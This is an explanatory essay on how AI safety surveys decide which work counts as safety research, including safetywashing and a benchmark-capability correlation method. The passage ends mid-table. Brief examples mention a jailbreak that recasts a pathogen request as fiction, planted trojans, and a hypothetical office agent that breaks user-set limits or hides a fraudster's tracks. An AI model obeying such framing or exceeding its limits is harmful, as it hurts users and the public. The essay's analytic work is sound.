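# Counting RLHF, robustness and other capability-correlated work as AI safety research

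## What field overviews count, and why some entries are disputed

AI safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Since the field is young and growing, people keep trying to map it. A field overview is any literature survey, taxonomy of research topics, database of papers or estimate of how many people work in the field that shows what AI safety research consists of.

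Every overview relies on an inclusion rule, a stated or implied test for which work counts, and its compilers have to write that rule themselves. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tracks AI safety papers. It found no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs, so its analysts wrote their own definition. They ask readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates. The hardest work to classify makes an AI system both safer in some respect and more useful.

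### Who reads an overview, and for what

Newcomers use overviews to learn what the field contains. Arb Research, a consultancy that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, says its latest edition is meant to help new researchers learn their options, the standing criticisms of each, and whom to ask for real information. The review organises some 800 links, and its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry. They wrote the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, partly for readers who wonder roughly how many people work on a given topic.

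Funders and policymakers want an overview that is more like a budget. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries issued *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), after a meeting that Singapore had organised to drive public and private investment in safety research. They say they want that research to keep pace with advancing capabilities, and they include a note that sorts the priorities by policy area for people who fund research or set standards.

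Field overviews shape readers' views of how large the field is, where its effort goes and whether safety is keeping up, and the inclusion rule can change all three. Arb Research, for example, estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on improving models by optimising their outputs, a category that includes much of the disputed work. Whether to count them affects the total more than most errors in counting everyone else. The rules also differ on matters that have little to do with capability. Casper and colleagues recently raised societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, to one of their four main areas, while Arb Research leaves it out.

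### Four kinds of disputed work

Preference fine-tuning trains a model towards outputs that people, or other models standing in for them, prefer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a small child can take. A rater compares two draft answers and picks the one that gives a dose by weight and warns against exceeding it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning, engineers collect many such choices, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This can easily be seen as safety work, because the rater's choice steers the chatbot away from a dangerous answer. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives RLHF as an example of teaching models human-aligned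 objectives.

But the rater has also rewarded the draft that got the dose right. Over thousands of questions about tax, grammar and Python, raters will tend to reward knowledge and skill, as paying customers do. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) sum up this objection as "Humans prefer smarter models" in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks. They don't rest their own case on it. They list it among several intuitive arguments for and against alignment research, and they consider the whole list a poor guide to what the research does.

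Instruction-following is the ability of a model to do what its user or operator has asked. For example, an AI agent told to free up disk space without touching the folder of family photographs leaves that folder alone. Arb Research names instruction-following in its definition of AI safety. One reason to include it is the distinction Ren and colleagues report between what an AI system can do and its "aimability", or how readily people can direct it towards a particular goal. A powerful system that nobody can direct is a hazard. But an assistant that ignores half of its instructions is also a bad product, so any company selling assistants would fix this even if it had no interest in AI safety. Carrying out a long and subtle instruction also takes general competence as well as obedience, and obedience doesn't protect anyone from a user whose instructions are harmful.

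Robustness has older safety credentials. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an early roadmap for the field, listed it as one of four problems ready for research and described it as withstanding hazards. The term covers how well a system's performance or intended behaviour holds up when inputs are unusual, corrupted or hostile. A car whose camera still recognises a stop sign half covered in snow is less likely to hit someone, and it is also easier to sell in snowy countries. Casper and colleagues make the commercial point about AI agents, where they count doubts about reliability and security among the leading bottlenecks to adoption and call progress "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Robustness also includes resistance to deliberate attack, as when a chatbot keeps refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen even after the user recasts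 the request as a scene in a novel. Ordinary customers have much less reason to pay for that, so the term covers work with quite different commercial appeal.

Factuality is how often a model's statements are true. When a lawyer asks for precedents, for example, a factual model cites only cases that exist. Improving factuality can reasonably count as safety work because fewer false statements mean fewer misled lawyers, patients and voters. But the simplest way to make a model right more often is to make it know more, which is close to the core of what people mean by capability. Factuality also differs from honesty, which is whether a model's statements match what the model itself represents as true. A model can therefore be honest but wrong if it is mistaken about the world, and accurate knowledge doesn't prevent it from misleading people.

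### General capability and differential progress

To argue about these cases with evidence, researchers need a way to distinguish a safety improvement from a general improvement. They start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers run the same way on many models to compare the results. Some benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, for instance with school mathematics or medical exam questions. Others are meant to test properties such as truthfulness, bias or resistance to attack, and their designers present them as measures of safety.

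General capability is what a model can do across many tasks. Researchers usually estimate it from a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, on the grounds that a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Ren and colleagues write in their study's abstract that most benchmarks seem to measure a similar underlying factor. General capability is narrower than commercial value. A change that makes a model cheaper to insure may add to its value without making it better at mathematics or medicine.

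If a safety benchmark ranks models in the same order as general capability does, one may suspect that it measures much the same thing. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two orderings. Rank the models by capability, rank them again by safety score, and for each model take the difference *d* between its two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

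Suppose five imaginary models, A to E, rank in that order on capability and in the order B, A, C, E, D on safety. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and values near 0 mean that a model's rank on one measure is little help in predicting its rank on the other. Because only the order matters, one test can report percentages and another a rating. But higher safety scores must always mean safer, so a benchmark that reports the share of attacks that succeed has to be converted to the share that fail. Ren and colleagues calculated such correlations across dozens of models and found that many were high.

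Differential safety progress is the improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying gain in general capability would bring. Again with invented figures, suppose that models at one level of capability typically turn down 70 per cent of harmful requests and that models at a somewhat higher level typically turn down 75. A company trains a new model at the higher level, uses a new safety technique, and finds that the model turns down 83 per cent. The company can truthfully announce a gain of 13 points over the older generation. Five of those points would be expected from any model of that capability, and the other 8 are differential progress. More generally,

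differential progress = *S* − *S*<sub>expected</sub>(*C*),

where *S* is the model's safety score, *C* its general capability and *S*<sub>expected</sub>(*C*) the score that is usual for models of that capability. The expected score is an estimate and will shift with the choice of comparison models, so the subtraction is less clean than it looks on paper.

Ren and colleagues contrast AI with ordinary computer systems, where people can tell a performance improvement from a security improvement fairly easily. They suggest that if the two were as entangled there as they are in AI, someone could pass off a faster machine as security research.

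### The word "safetywashing"

This kind of mislabelling came to be called safetywashing in online communities concerned with AI risk. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself or its products look kinder to the environment than they are. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and had advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected that as the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to mislabel their projects in this way.

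Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A reader replied under his post that the term had been well known among the people they talked to while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl answered that he had searched LessWrong and Google beforehand without finding much. A post titled "Beware safety-washing" followed on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023.

In these posts, "safetywashing" mainly describes how companies and researchers portray themselves. In 2024, Ren and colleagues gave it a narrower technical meaning, which is treating a technique as safety research although it does not improve safety disproportionately to a system's other properties. This definition does not require an intent to deceive, and measurements can support or undermine the accusation. That is an advantage over the greenwashing analogy, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, whereas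 people who work on AI disagree about the right approach to safety. Without an agreed measurement, "safetywashing" can easily become an insult for a research programme one dislikes.

### Three questions behind one argument

In discussing greenwashing, Scholl conceded that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good for the environment, even if the hotels mostly want to save on laundry. AI work labeled as safety research can likewise be beneficial even if the label is misleading. Disputes over what to count as safety research often conflate the benefit, its cause and the label, and it helps to ask about each separately.

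One can judge whether a system is safer by looking at the system and the world it operates in, without knowing who did what. If a medical model makes fewer mistakes, its patients are better off, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger data centre. The answer still depends on which harms one has in mind, because error rates can fall while overall risk rises. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more damage in malicious hands. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs (2026)*, a blog post from March 2026, similarly argues that more capable models have become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that greater capability brings.

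Crediting safety research with an improvement requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. A chatbot may invent fewer court cases than its predecessor because its developers trained it on more text, because raters penalised inventions, or because it can now look cases up. To begin separating these causes, researchers have to test the same model with and without a given technique, and someone still has to decide which techniques count as safety research. At most large developers, the staff who make a model agreeable to users and the staff who make it refuse dangerous requests work on the same stage of training.

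Whether the work should be counted or funded as safety research depends on what the count or the money is for, so no measurement alone can settle it. Arb Research notes that most of the industry already pays for the optimisation of model outputs. A philanthropist with a limited budget has good reason to fund other work, since companies will keep paying for this regardless. Someone compiling a history of what has made AI systems safer has equally good reason to include it. A rule that excluded every technique once it became profitable would make the field appear never to have produced anything useful.

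Whether work counts as safety research is a separate question from whether it has made AI systems safer. A larger training run may reduce false statements even if no one has done any safety research. Arb Research lists work on detecting deception from a model's internal activity, though it may not yet have made any product safer, because the work is meant to catch a kind of failure that better general performance might hide.

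## Writing the inclusion rule: the definitions in use

Compilers of field overviews have used five criteria to decide what counts as AI safety research: a paper's topic, its stated aim, its expected effect on safety relative to capability, whether measurements can separate its goal from general capability, and who did the work. Several overviews combine two of these. A paper on instruction-following can be included under one criterion but excluded under another.

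### Rules by topic

A compiler applies a topic rule by listing subjects and checking each paper against the list. ETO has published its list and its reasoning. It defines AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. ETO reasons that good test results don't guarantee good behaviour, because a system in use may receive data that differs from its training data, and possibly malicious inputs.

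Taken alone, the part about intended functions would let in almost any product improvement, since a more accurate spam filter does its job more effectively. ETO's analysts narrow the definition with the words "focused on". Safety in their sense has to be the paper's main subject, and the connection has to be direct. A short impact assessment at the end of an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. A new variant of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step during training, doesn't qualify either if it simply makes AI systems more accurate or efficient in general. The analysts acknowledge that accuracy has some relevance to robustness but consider the link too indirect.

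"Intended" also needs interpretation, because developers often leave their intentions unstated. The analysts assume that nobody intends what a reasonable third party would condemn, such as a self-driving car killing people. Side effects must follow directly from what the deployed system does, so the rule excludes a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments.

The topics that usually qualify include robustness, explainability, undesired bias, monitoring and control, and alignment with human values and intentions. Research agendas usually don't qualify, and neither does most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. When a paper's relevance is unclear, the analysts assume it falls outside the definition. ETO still calls the definition "broad by design" because it wanted to capture many plausible ideas of what safety is. It warns readers with a narrower idea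 that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind.

The exclusion of general accuracy gains depends on a paper's main subject, not on whether its method improves capabilities. Suppose one team publishes a training method that makes an image classifier more accurate, and a second team publishes a method that keeps a classifier accurate when the camera lens is dirty. The rule excludes the first paper and includes the second. It would do so even if both teams had found the same method, and it helped with clean and dirty lenses alike, because each team chose its paper's main subject when writing it up. Generalisation, which ETO lists under robustness, is even harder to classify, because doing well on new data is what most machine learning researchers mean by accuracy.

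The definition doesn't name RLHF, instruction-following or factuality. Preference fine-tuning and instruction-following fit easily under alignment with human intentions. But ETO adds that papers that justify their value by benchmark gains are less likely to qualify, and a paper on instruction-following may well do that. The definition also excludes work on general accuracy, which would rule out most work on factuality unless it tested or monitored a system in deployment.

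ETO staff labelled only a sample of the papers by hand. The analysts then built "labelling functions", rules of thumb for guessing from keywords or the year of publication whether an article concerns safety. They kept the functions with at least 74 per cent precision, which means that at least 74 of every 100 articles a function flagged did concern safety. They used the combined guesses to train a classifier, which sorted all the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection. The 74 per cent threshold applies to the separate functions and gives little indication of the error in the final counts. Still, whether a disputed paper is counted may depend as much on its vocabulary as on the wording of the definition.

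Other topic lists have no clause about capability. The 2025 taxonomy by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) files RLHF under value learning and specification, next to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from observed behaviour. It puts fairness in a final group of topics "less associated with" safety, whereas ETO includes undesired bias in its list. Robustness appears on every list. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Ji and colleagues, makes it one of four objectives of alignment, along with interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier treated robustness as a separate problem from alignment, a difference that *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also describes. The placement of robustness doesn't affect a total for AI safety as a whole, but it makes a large difference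 when comparing figures for "alignment" from different overviews.

### Rules by stated aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety by aim alone. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Someone counting papers under this rule looks for the stated purpose, usually in the abstract or introduction, and doesn't have to find out whether the work achieved it.

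In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) applied a rule of this kind to a large body of papers. In November 2023 they searched two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 more by snowball sampling, which meant following citations from 11 well-known papers. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers too specific to one application to offer general lessons. This left 383 papers, or about one in seven.

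Their most-cited examples include a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which they file under risks from a lack of control enforcement. The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers, including poor classification performance and failure to generalise from badly labelled data. Without the stated motivation, much of this would look like ordinary machine learning. The search terms also contributed to the result, since they included "robust", which brings in a lot of robustness research.

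A rule based on a paper's aim is easy to apply but also easy to satisfy. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to describe their work in terms of safety when they apply for grants, even when it mostly advances capabilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise a related problem with a narrower rule that would admit only work on catastrophic harms from future systems. They write that two papers could report similar experiments but only one might present its contribution in terms of future systems, so the rule would favor people who already shared that outlook. Their own rule has a similar problem, because only one of the two papers might mention harm.

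A rule based on stated aims can also exclude too much. Arb Research describes the optimisation of model outputs, which it calls iterative alignment, as an enormous and "unselfconscious" agenda without leaders. If many of the engineers involved don't consider their work safety research, applying that rule strictly would exclude much of the largest group of people in the overview.

### Rules by expected effect

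Under an effect rule, work counts if it is expected to produce differential safety progress. Hendrycks and colleagues moved towards such a rule in 2021. They first defined machine learning safety research by its aim of making the technology's adoption more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and rare but severe risks. They then focused on problems where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or which seemed likely to get harder during the decade for other reasons. Problems that bigger models would solve on their own had a weaker case for inclusion in the roadmap.

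A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a procedure for researchers to test their own methods. They first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack. They then measure its effect on correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or an agent's reward in Atari games. If the safety metric improves and the capability measures barely change, the method has improved the balance between safety and capabilities. If both improve, the researchers need more evidence before they can claim a differential gain.

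Compilers will find the rule harder to apply than authors do. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on an entry, which is too little time to rerun a training experiment. If a paper doesn't report the second measurement, the compiler has to guess, and such guesses have a poor record. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be unrelated to capability. The rule also fits some work badly. For example, a mathematical argument about why an agent might resist being switched off doesn't change any metric when it is published, though it may later influence the people who build agents.

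### Rules by measurement

Ren and colleagues use data rather than expectation to decide what counts as AI safety. For machine learning research, they define the field by its goals, which must be distinct from one another and "empirically separable" from general gains in capability. To apply the definition, someone counting safety work takes a benchmark used to measure a goal and checks across many models whether scores simply rise with general capability. If they do, the goal as currently measured doesn't qualify. Their study also surveys the main areas of safety research, using this rule to judge each area by its benchmarks.

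The separability definition applies to a whole research goal and depends on how existing models score on it, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's effect rule applies to one method and depends on what it does to a model. A method can therefore improve the balance between safety and capability even though scores on the goal it serves tend to rise with general capability.

The rule gives no answer for areas without a benchmark. Ren and colleagues leave out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. An overview that included only measured goals would have to drop them too, along with most theory and governance. The rule's answers can also change over time. Ren and colleagues say that some older robustness benchmarks may have captured something distinct in earlier models, although they now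 rank models much as general performance does. They accept this, and describe safety properties as a set of demands that changes over time. This makes it awkward to count papers over a decade, because the same paper might qualify in the year it came out and fail a few years later.

### Rules by community or affiliation

The last option is to go by who did the work or where it appeared. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or whose first author gave one of these companies as an affiliation. They then kept only the papers they judged, usually from the title and abstract, to be relevant to "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

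Of the 80 papers that remained, 31 (39 per cent) were about improving human feedback, a category in which RLHF is a key technique. Another 24 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. Ren and colleagues did not measure this area. Robustness accounted for 13 per cent and honesty for 4 per cent.

Delaney and colleagues knew that the largest category was disputable. They write that RLHF began as a safety technique and also makes systems more helpful to users, and that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. They included the category, and separately assessed how far reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product would lead companies to do the work in each category anyway. They concluded that three areas with few or no company papers were unlikely to attract much more company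 effort: small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour built for study, safety in interactions between several AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. That conclusion would help a philanthropist more than simply removing RLHF from the list, because it indicates where outside money might add something.

Affiliation alone is a poor guide. Ren and colleagues argue that it leads to "safety by association", where papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers count as safety research by default, even if they would be ordinary capabilities papers with a different framing and different authors. An affiliation rule also excludes relevant work by people outside the community, and it depends on what the community publishes. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may hold back research that makes systems both safer and more capable, since publishing it would help competitors.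 Their count may therefore understate the kind of work in dispute, even though human feedback already ranks first in it.

Arb Research's review also applies this rule to a small extent. It covers all posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work, and it accepts that a research agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological" about its leaders and collaborators.

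### How the rules treat the disputed work

The table below shows how these overviews and definitions treat the four disputed kinds of work. "By rule" means the compilers don't discuss that kind of work by name, so the verdict follows from their general rule.

| Overview or definition | Main kind of rule | Preference fine-tuning | Instruction-following | Robustness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
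| ETO | Topic | Split by rule: fits alignment with intentions, less likely if the paper rests on benchmark gains | Split by rule, on the same grounds | Included | Split by rule: general accuracy out, testing in deployment in |
| CHAI researcher's taxonomy | Topic | Included, as value learning | Included by rule, under the same heading | Included | Split by rule: calibration in, plain accuracy has no heading |
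| Arb Research | Topic and community | Included | Included | Split: jailbreaks, poisoned data and goal failures in, ordinary noise has no entry | Split: lie detection in, plain accuracy has no entry |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Stated aim | Included | Included | Included | Split by rule: depends on the stated motivation |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Stated aim | Included | Split by rule: depends on the aim | Included | Split by rule: in where the aim is to reduce harm from misinformation |
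| Delaney and colleagues | Affiliation and topic | Included | Included by rule, as human feedback | Included | Split: honesty in, plain accuracy has no category |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Effect | Split: lasting human values preferred to task preferences | Split by rule: depends on the capability gain | Included as an area, with each method open to the same test | Split: honesty and calibration in, accuracy out |
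| Ren and colleagues | Measurement | Excluded as now measured | Excluded as now measured | Split by benchmark | Split: accuracy out, some measures of calibration in |

Every definition includes robustness in some form, and nearly every one includes only some factuality work. Compilers who divide factuality by subject tend to separate honesty or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) from plain accuracy. Compilers disagree most about preference fine-tuning and instruction-following. Those who select by topic, aim or affiliation mostly include both, while those who test for capability gains include only part of that work or exclude it.

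### The case for a broad boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their definition by conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which concept people should have, as well as which one they have now. They distinguish the concept researchers believe they apply from the one that actually guides their choices. They suspect that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, yet treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Field overviews can show the same gap when they open with a broad definition but then list a much narrower range of work.

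They want a concept of AI safety to explain why the recognised research programmes belong to one field and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. On the first aim, they argue that defining the field by catastrophic risk alone would divide its central work. Research on adversarial robustness, fine-tuning with human preferences and interpretability concerns present systems as much as future ones, and none of it is deeply connected to a particular scale of harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. Defining the field by engineering methods would instead leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

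On the second, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One sets its priorities and picks its experts purely by expected contribution to reducing harm. The others restrict themselves in advance, either to future catastrophes or to engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the restricted communities to reduce harm less effectively, because their restrictions will automatically exclude some useful projects. They also answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. If work on catastrophic risk does the most to reduce harm, they argue, the unrestricted community will put it first.

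Even a definition this broad has limits. Work on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, or on justice for those it has already harmed, can fall outside it because the goal is not to prevent harm. Research on how AI might help people flourish also falls outside. A project may also belong to several fields at once. This may be the most useful point for the disputed cases, because showing that a technique is capabilities research doesn't show that it isn't also safety research, or the reverse.

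Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that identifying AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. They don't ask anyone to stop working on existential risk. They present AI safety as a continuation of older safety practice in fields like aviation. On this view, robustness to noise clearly belongs in AI safety, just as reliability belongs in aircraft engineering, and commercial demand for it is no reason to exclude it.

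Both papers make a good case against limiting the field to catastrophes. Neither sets out to answer a critic who accepts every kind of harm and objects only to work that mainly makes models more capable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second argument even gives this critic some support. Their ideal community sets priorities by expected contribution to reducing harm, but their definition admits projects by aim, and a well-meant project may contribute nothing. If the purpose of the concept is to reduce harm, the critic can ask why membership should depend on intentions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best reply is probably that a field has to admit work before anyone knows whether it succeeds, as medicine does with drugs that later fail their trials.

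They also warn that a narrow definition of safety can enable safetywashing, as a wide one can. If "safety" meant only future catastrophes, developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

### The case for an effect-based boundary

Hendrycks and Mazeika start from the premise that greater capability can prevent accidents but also make misuse worse. They distinguish a good mind from a good character, since an agent may be knowledgeable, quick and rigorous without being honest or kind. When a safety metric rises together with capability, the overall effect on safety is therefore unclear.

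Their notional equation for risk makes the point more exact:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is, exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. Robustness research lowers vulnerability, but if the same method also makes the model much more capable, it may raise the severity of the harm the model could do. Total risk may then fall, stay level or grow, and the robustness score alone can't show which.

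They illustrate the choice with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on a safety metric and has the same general capability. Model C scores higher than A on both. They call C's extra capability a "capabilities externality", a side effect the safety researcher may not have wanted, and consider B the clearer improvement. They speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", since neither quantity has a natural unit and a numerical ratio would mean little.

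Hendrycks and Mazeika give preference fine-tuning as one of their main examples of such a side effect, since users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling longer-lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than preferences about tasks like summarising or writing code. Similarly, they advise researchers to work on honesty and calibration rather than truthfulness, because improving accuracy plainly advances capability.

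Work that improves capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. An agent with a better model of the world is more capable and may cause fewer unintended consequences. Under a rule based only on topic, someone could count all of this as safety research, which would leave little AI research outside the category.

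The argument rests mainly on the division of labour. Plenty of people already work on general capability, so a safety researcher who joins them is adding to the best-supplied part of the field. The argument doesn't require anyone to think that capability is bad, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say expressly that humanity will need it to reach its full potential. Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems can be studied already, and that safety researchers can wait for others to supply the capability and then use it. They are also unpersuaded by teams that want to race ahead because they think their own motives are the purest, and doubt that anyone could reliably keep such a lead.

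Hendrycks and Mazeika can point to anomaly detection, the attempt to recognise inputs unlike any in a model's training data, as a case where safety progress can be separated from capability gains. Across ordinary image models, better accuracy goes with better detection, so building a larger model would seem to count as safety progress. But some methods improve detection without adding much accuracy, and those are the ones they would credit.

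In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against applying the rule too strictly. Drawing on research into accidents in complex systems, they argue that it is simplistic to demand that all work reduce risk directly. An organisation's safety culture, the cost of safety features and the quality of its monitoring tools all affect accidents indirectly, and two numbers from a training run do not measure these effects. An effect rule works best for methods that change a model, so a compiler who extends it to the whole field will need some other way to admit work whose benefits are diffuse.

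### One paper under both boundaries

A hypothetical paper on AI agents that carry out office tasks fine-tunes a model on thousands of instructions that contain a limit, such as "clear out my inbox but leave anything from the hospital". After the training, the model breaks the stated limit in 12 per cent of test tasks, down from 20 per cent, and its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning rises from 60 to 64. The paper's introduction gives its aim as stopping agents from destroying things that people have told them to leave alone.

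The paper counts as safety research under the Safety Conception, and the compiler can tell this from its first page. The rise in the general score is irrelevant. But if another team ran the same experiment and wrote an introduction about saving office workers an hour a day, the rule would exclude their paper, even though users of either model would be equally safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, since they are defining a field of inquiry and people can make the world safer without belonging to it. The exclusion is more of a problem for a compiler who wants to know how much research bears on the safety of agents.

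Under the effect rule the introductions don't matter, so either both papers count or neither does. The first measurement shows fewer broken limits and the second shows more general capability, so the new model resembles model C. To find out whether the balance improved, the researchers need to compare it with another copy of the original model, trained on the same number of ordinary instructions with no limits in them. If this copy also reaches 64 on the general test but breaks limits in 15 per cent of tasks, then five of the eight percentage points by which broken limits fell came with general improvement, and the special examples added three.

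Whether three points are enough depends on which of Hendrycks and Mazeika's two standards the compiler adopts. The paper meets the milder one, which requires an improvement in the balance. It probably fails the more cautious one, which also requires the method to have almost no effect on general capability, unless the compiler looks only at what the special examples added. Without the extra training run, which was optional, nobody could tell whether the paper passes.

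Neither boundary handles malicious users well. An agent that respects limits more faithfully may also follow a fraudster's instructions more faithfully, including a request to leave no trace in the sent folder. The paper would still count as safety research by its aim. Whether it counted by its effect would depend on whether the safety metric included harmful instructions, and on how the metric weighted one successful fraud against a number of rescued emails.

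A compiler can avoid some of this by keeping the two judgements separate. The overview could include the paper based on its topic or aim, and record in another column whether the paper measured general capability and what it found, much as Delaney and colleagues recorded commercial incentives beside their categories. Readers who prefer the stricter boundary could then exclude the paper, and a blank in that column would mean the question was still open.

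## Testing whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability

Researchers need scores from many models on many tests to learn whether a whole benchmark tracks general capability, because a single training experiment shows only what one method does to one model. Ren and colleagues say they were the first to do this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2023 and the first half of 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the figures describe that period. The method is less dated, and anyone with a spreadsheet of benchmark scores can repeat it.

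### One capabilities score per model

The team tested 26 chat models, which developers had fine-tuned for conversation, and 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. All came from families with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis, partly because it couldn't easily get the probabilities that some of the tests require.

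The researchers ran every model on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects). They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This kept benchmarks with widely spread scores from outweighing those on which most models score about the same.

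Next they looked for 12 weights, one per benchmark. Multiplying a model's standardised scores by these weights and adding up the products gives a single number for that model, and the team wanted the weights that spread the models out as far as possible. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component. The capabilities score of model *i* is

*C*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i,1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>*z*<sub>i,12</sub>, with *w*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *w*<sub>12</sub>² = 1,

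where *z*<sub>i,j</sub> is the model's standardised score on benchmark *j*. Without the condition on the right, one could spread the models out simply by making every weight larger.

The score reflects what the benchmarks have in common, and a model's particular strengths mostly cancel out. With only two benchmarks that correlate positively, for example, both weights are about 0.71. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both gets a score of 1.41, while a model that is one above on the first and one below on the second gets 0. Among the real chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored highest at 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56. These scores are meaningful only within the group of models used to compute them.

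The capabilities score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results, and 78.3 per cent for the base models. It does not capture differences such as a model being better at mathematics than expected from its other results. Results on two benchmarks matched the rest less closely: MATH and LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage.

The team also presented the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, where a reader asked why they hadn't just averaged the scores. A co-author replied that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but suspected that plain averages would produce very similar results. The study's figures support this. Among chat models, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Twelve equally weighted benchmarks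 with that average correlation would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70.2 per cent of the variance. The best weights raised this only to 70.8 per cent, so a compiler who averages standardised scores probably loses very little.

### Comparing two rankings

The team then ran each safety benchmark on the same models and reversed the scores where necessary so that higher meant safer. A benchmark's capabilities correlation is Spearman's rank correlation between the models' safety scores on it and their capabilities scores. The table below shows the calculation for five imaginary models on two imaginary safety benchmarks, P and Q. Rank 1 is the most capable or the safest model, and *d* is again the difference between a model's two ranks.

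| Model | Capability rank | Rank on P | *d*² for P | Rank on Q | *d*² for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 22 |

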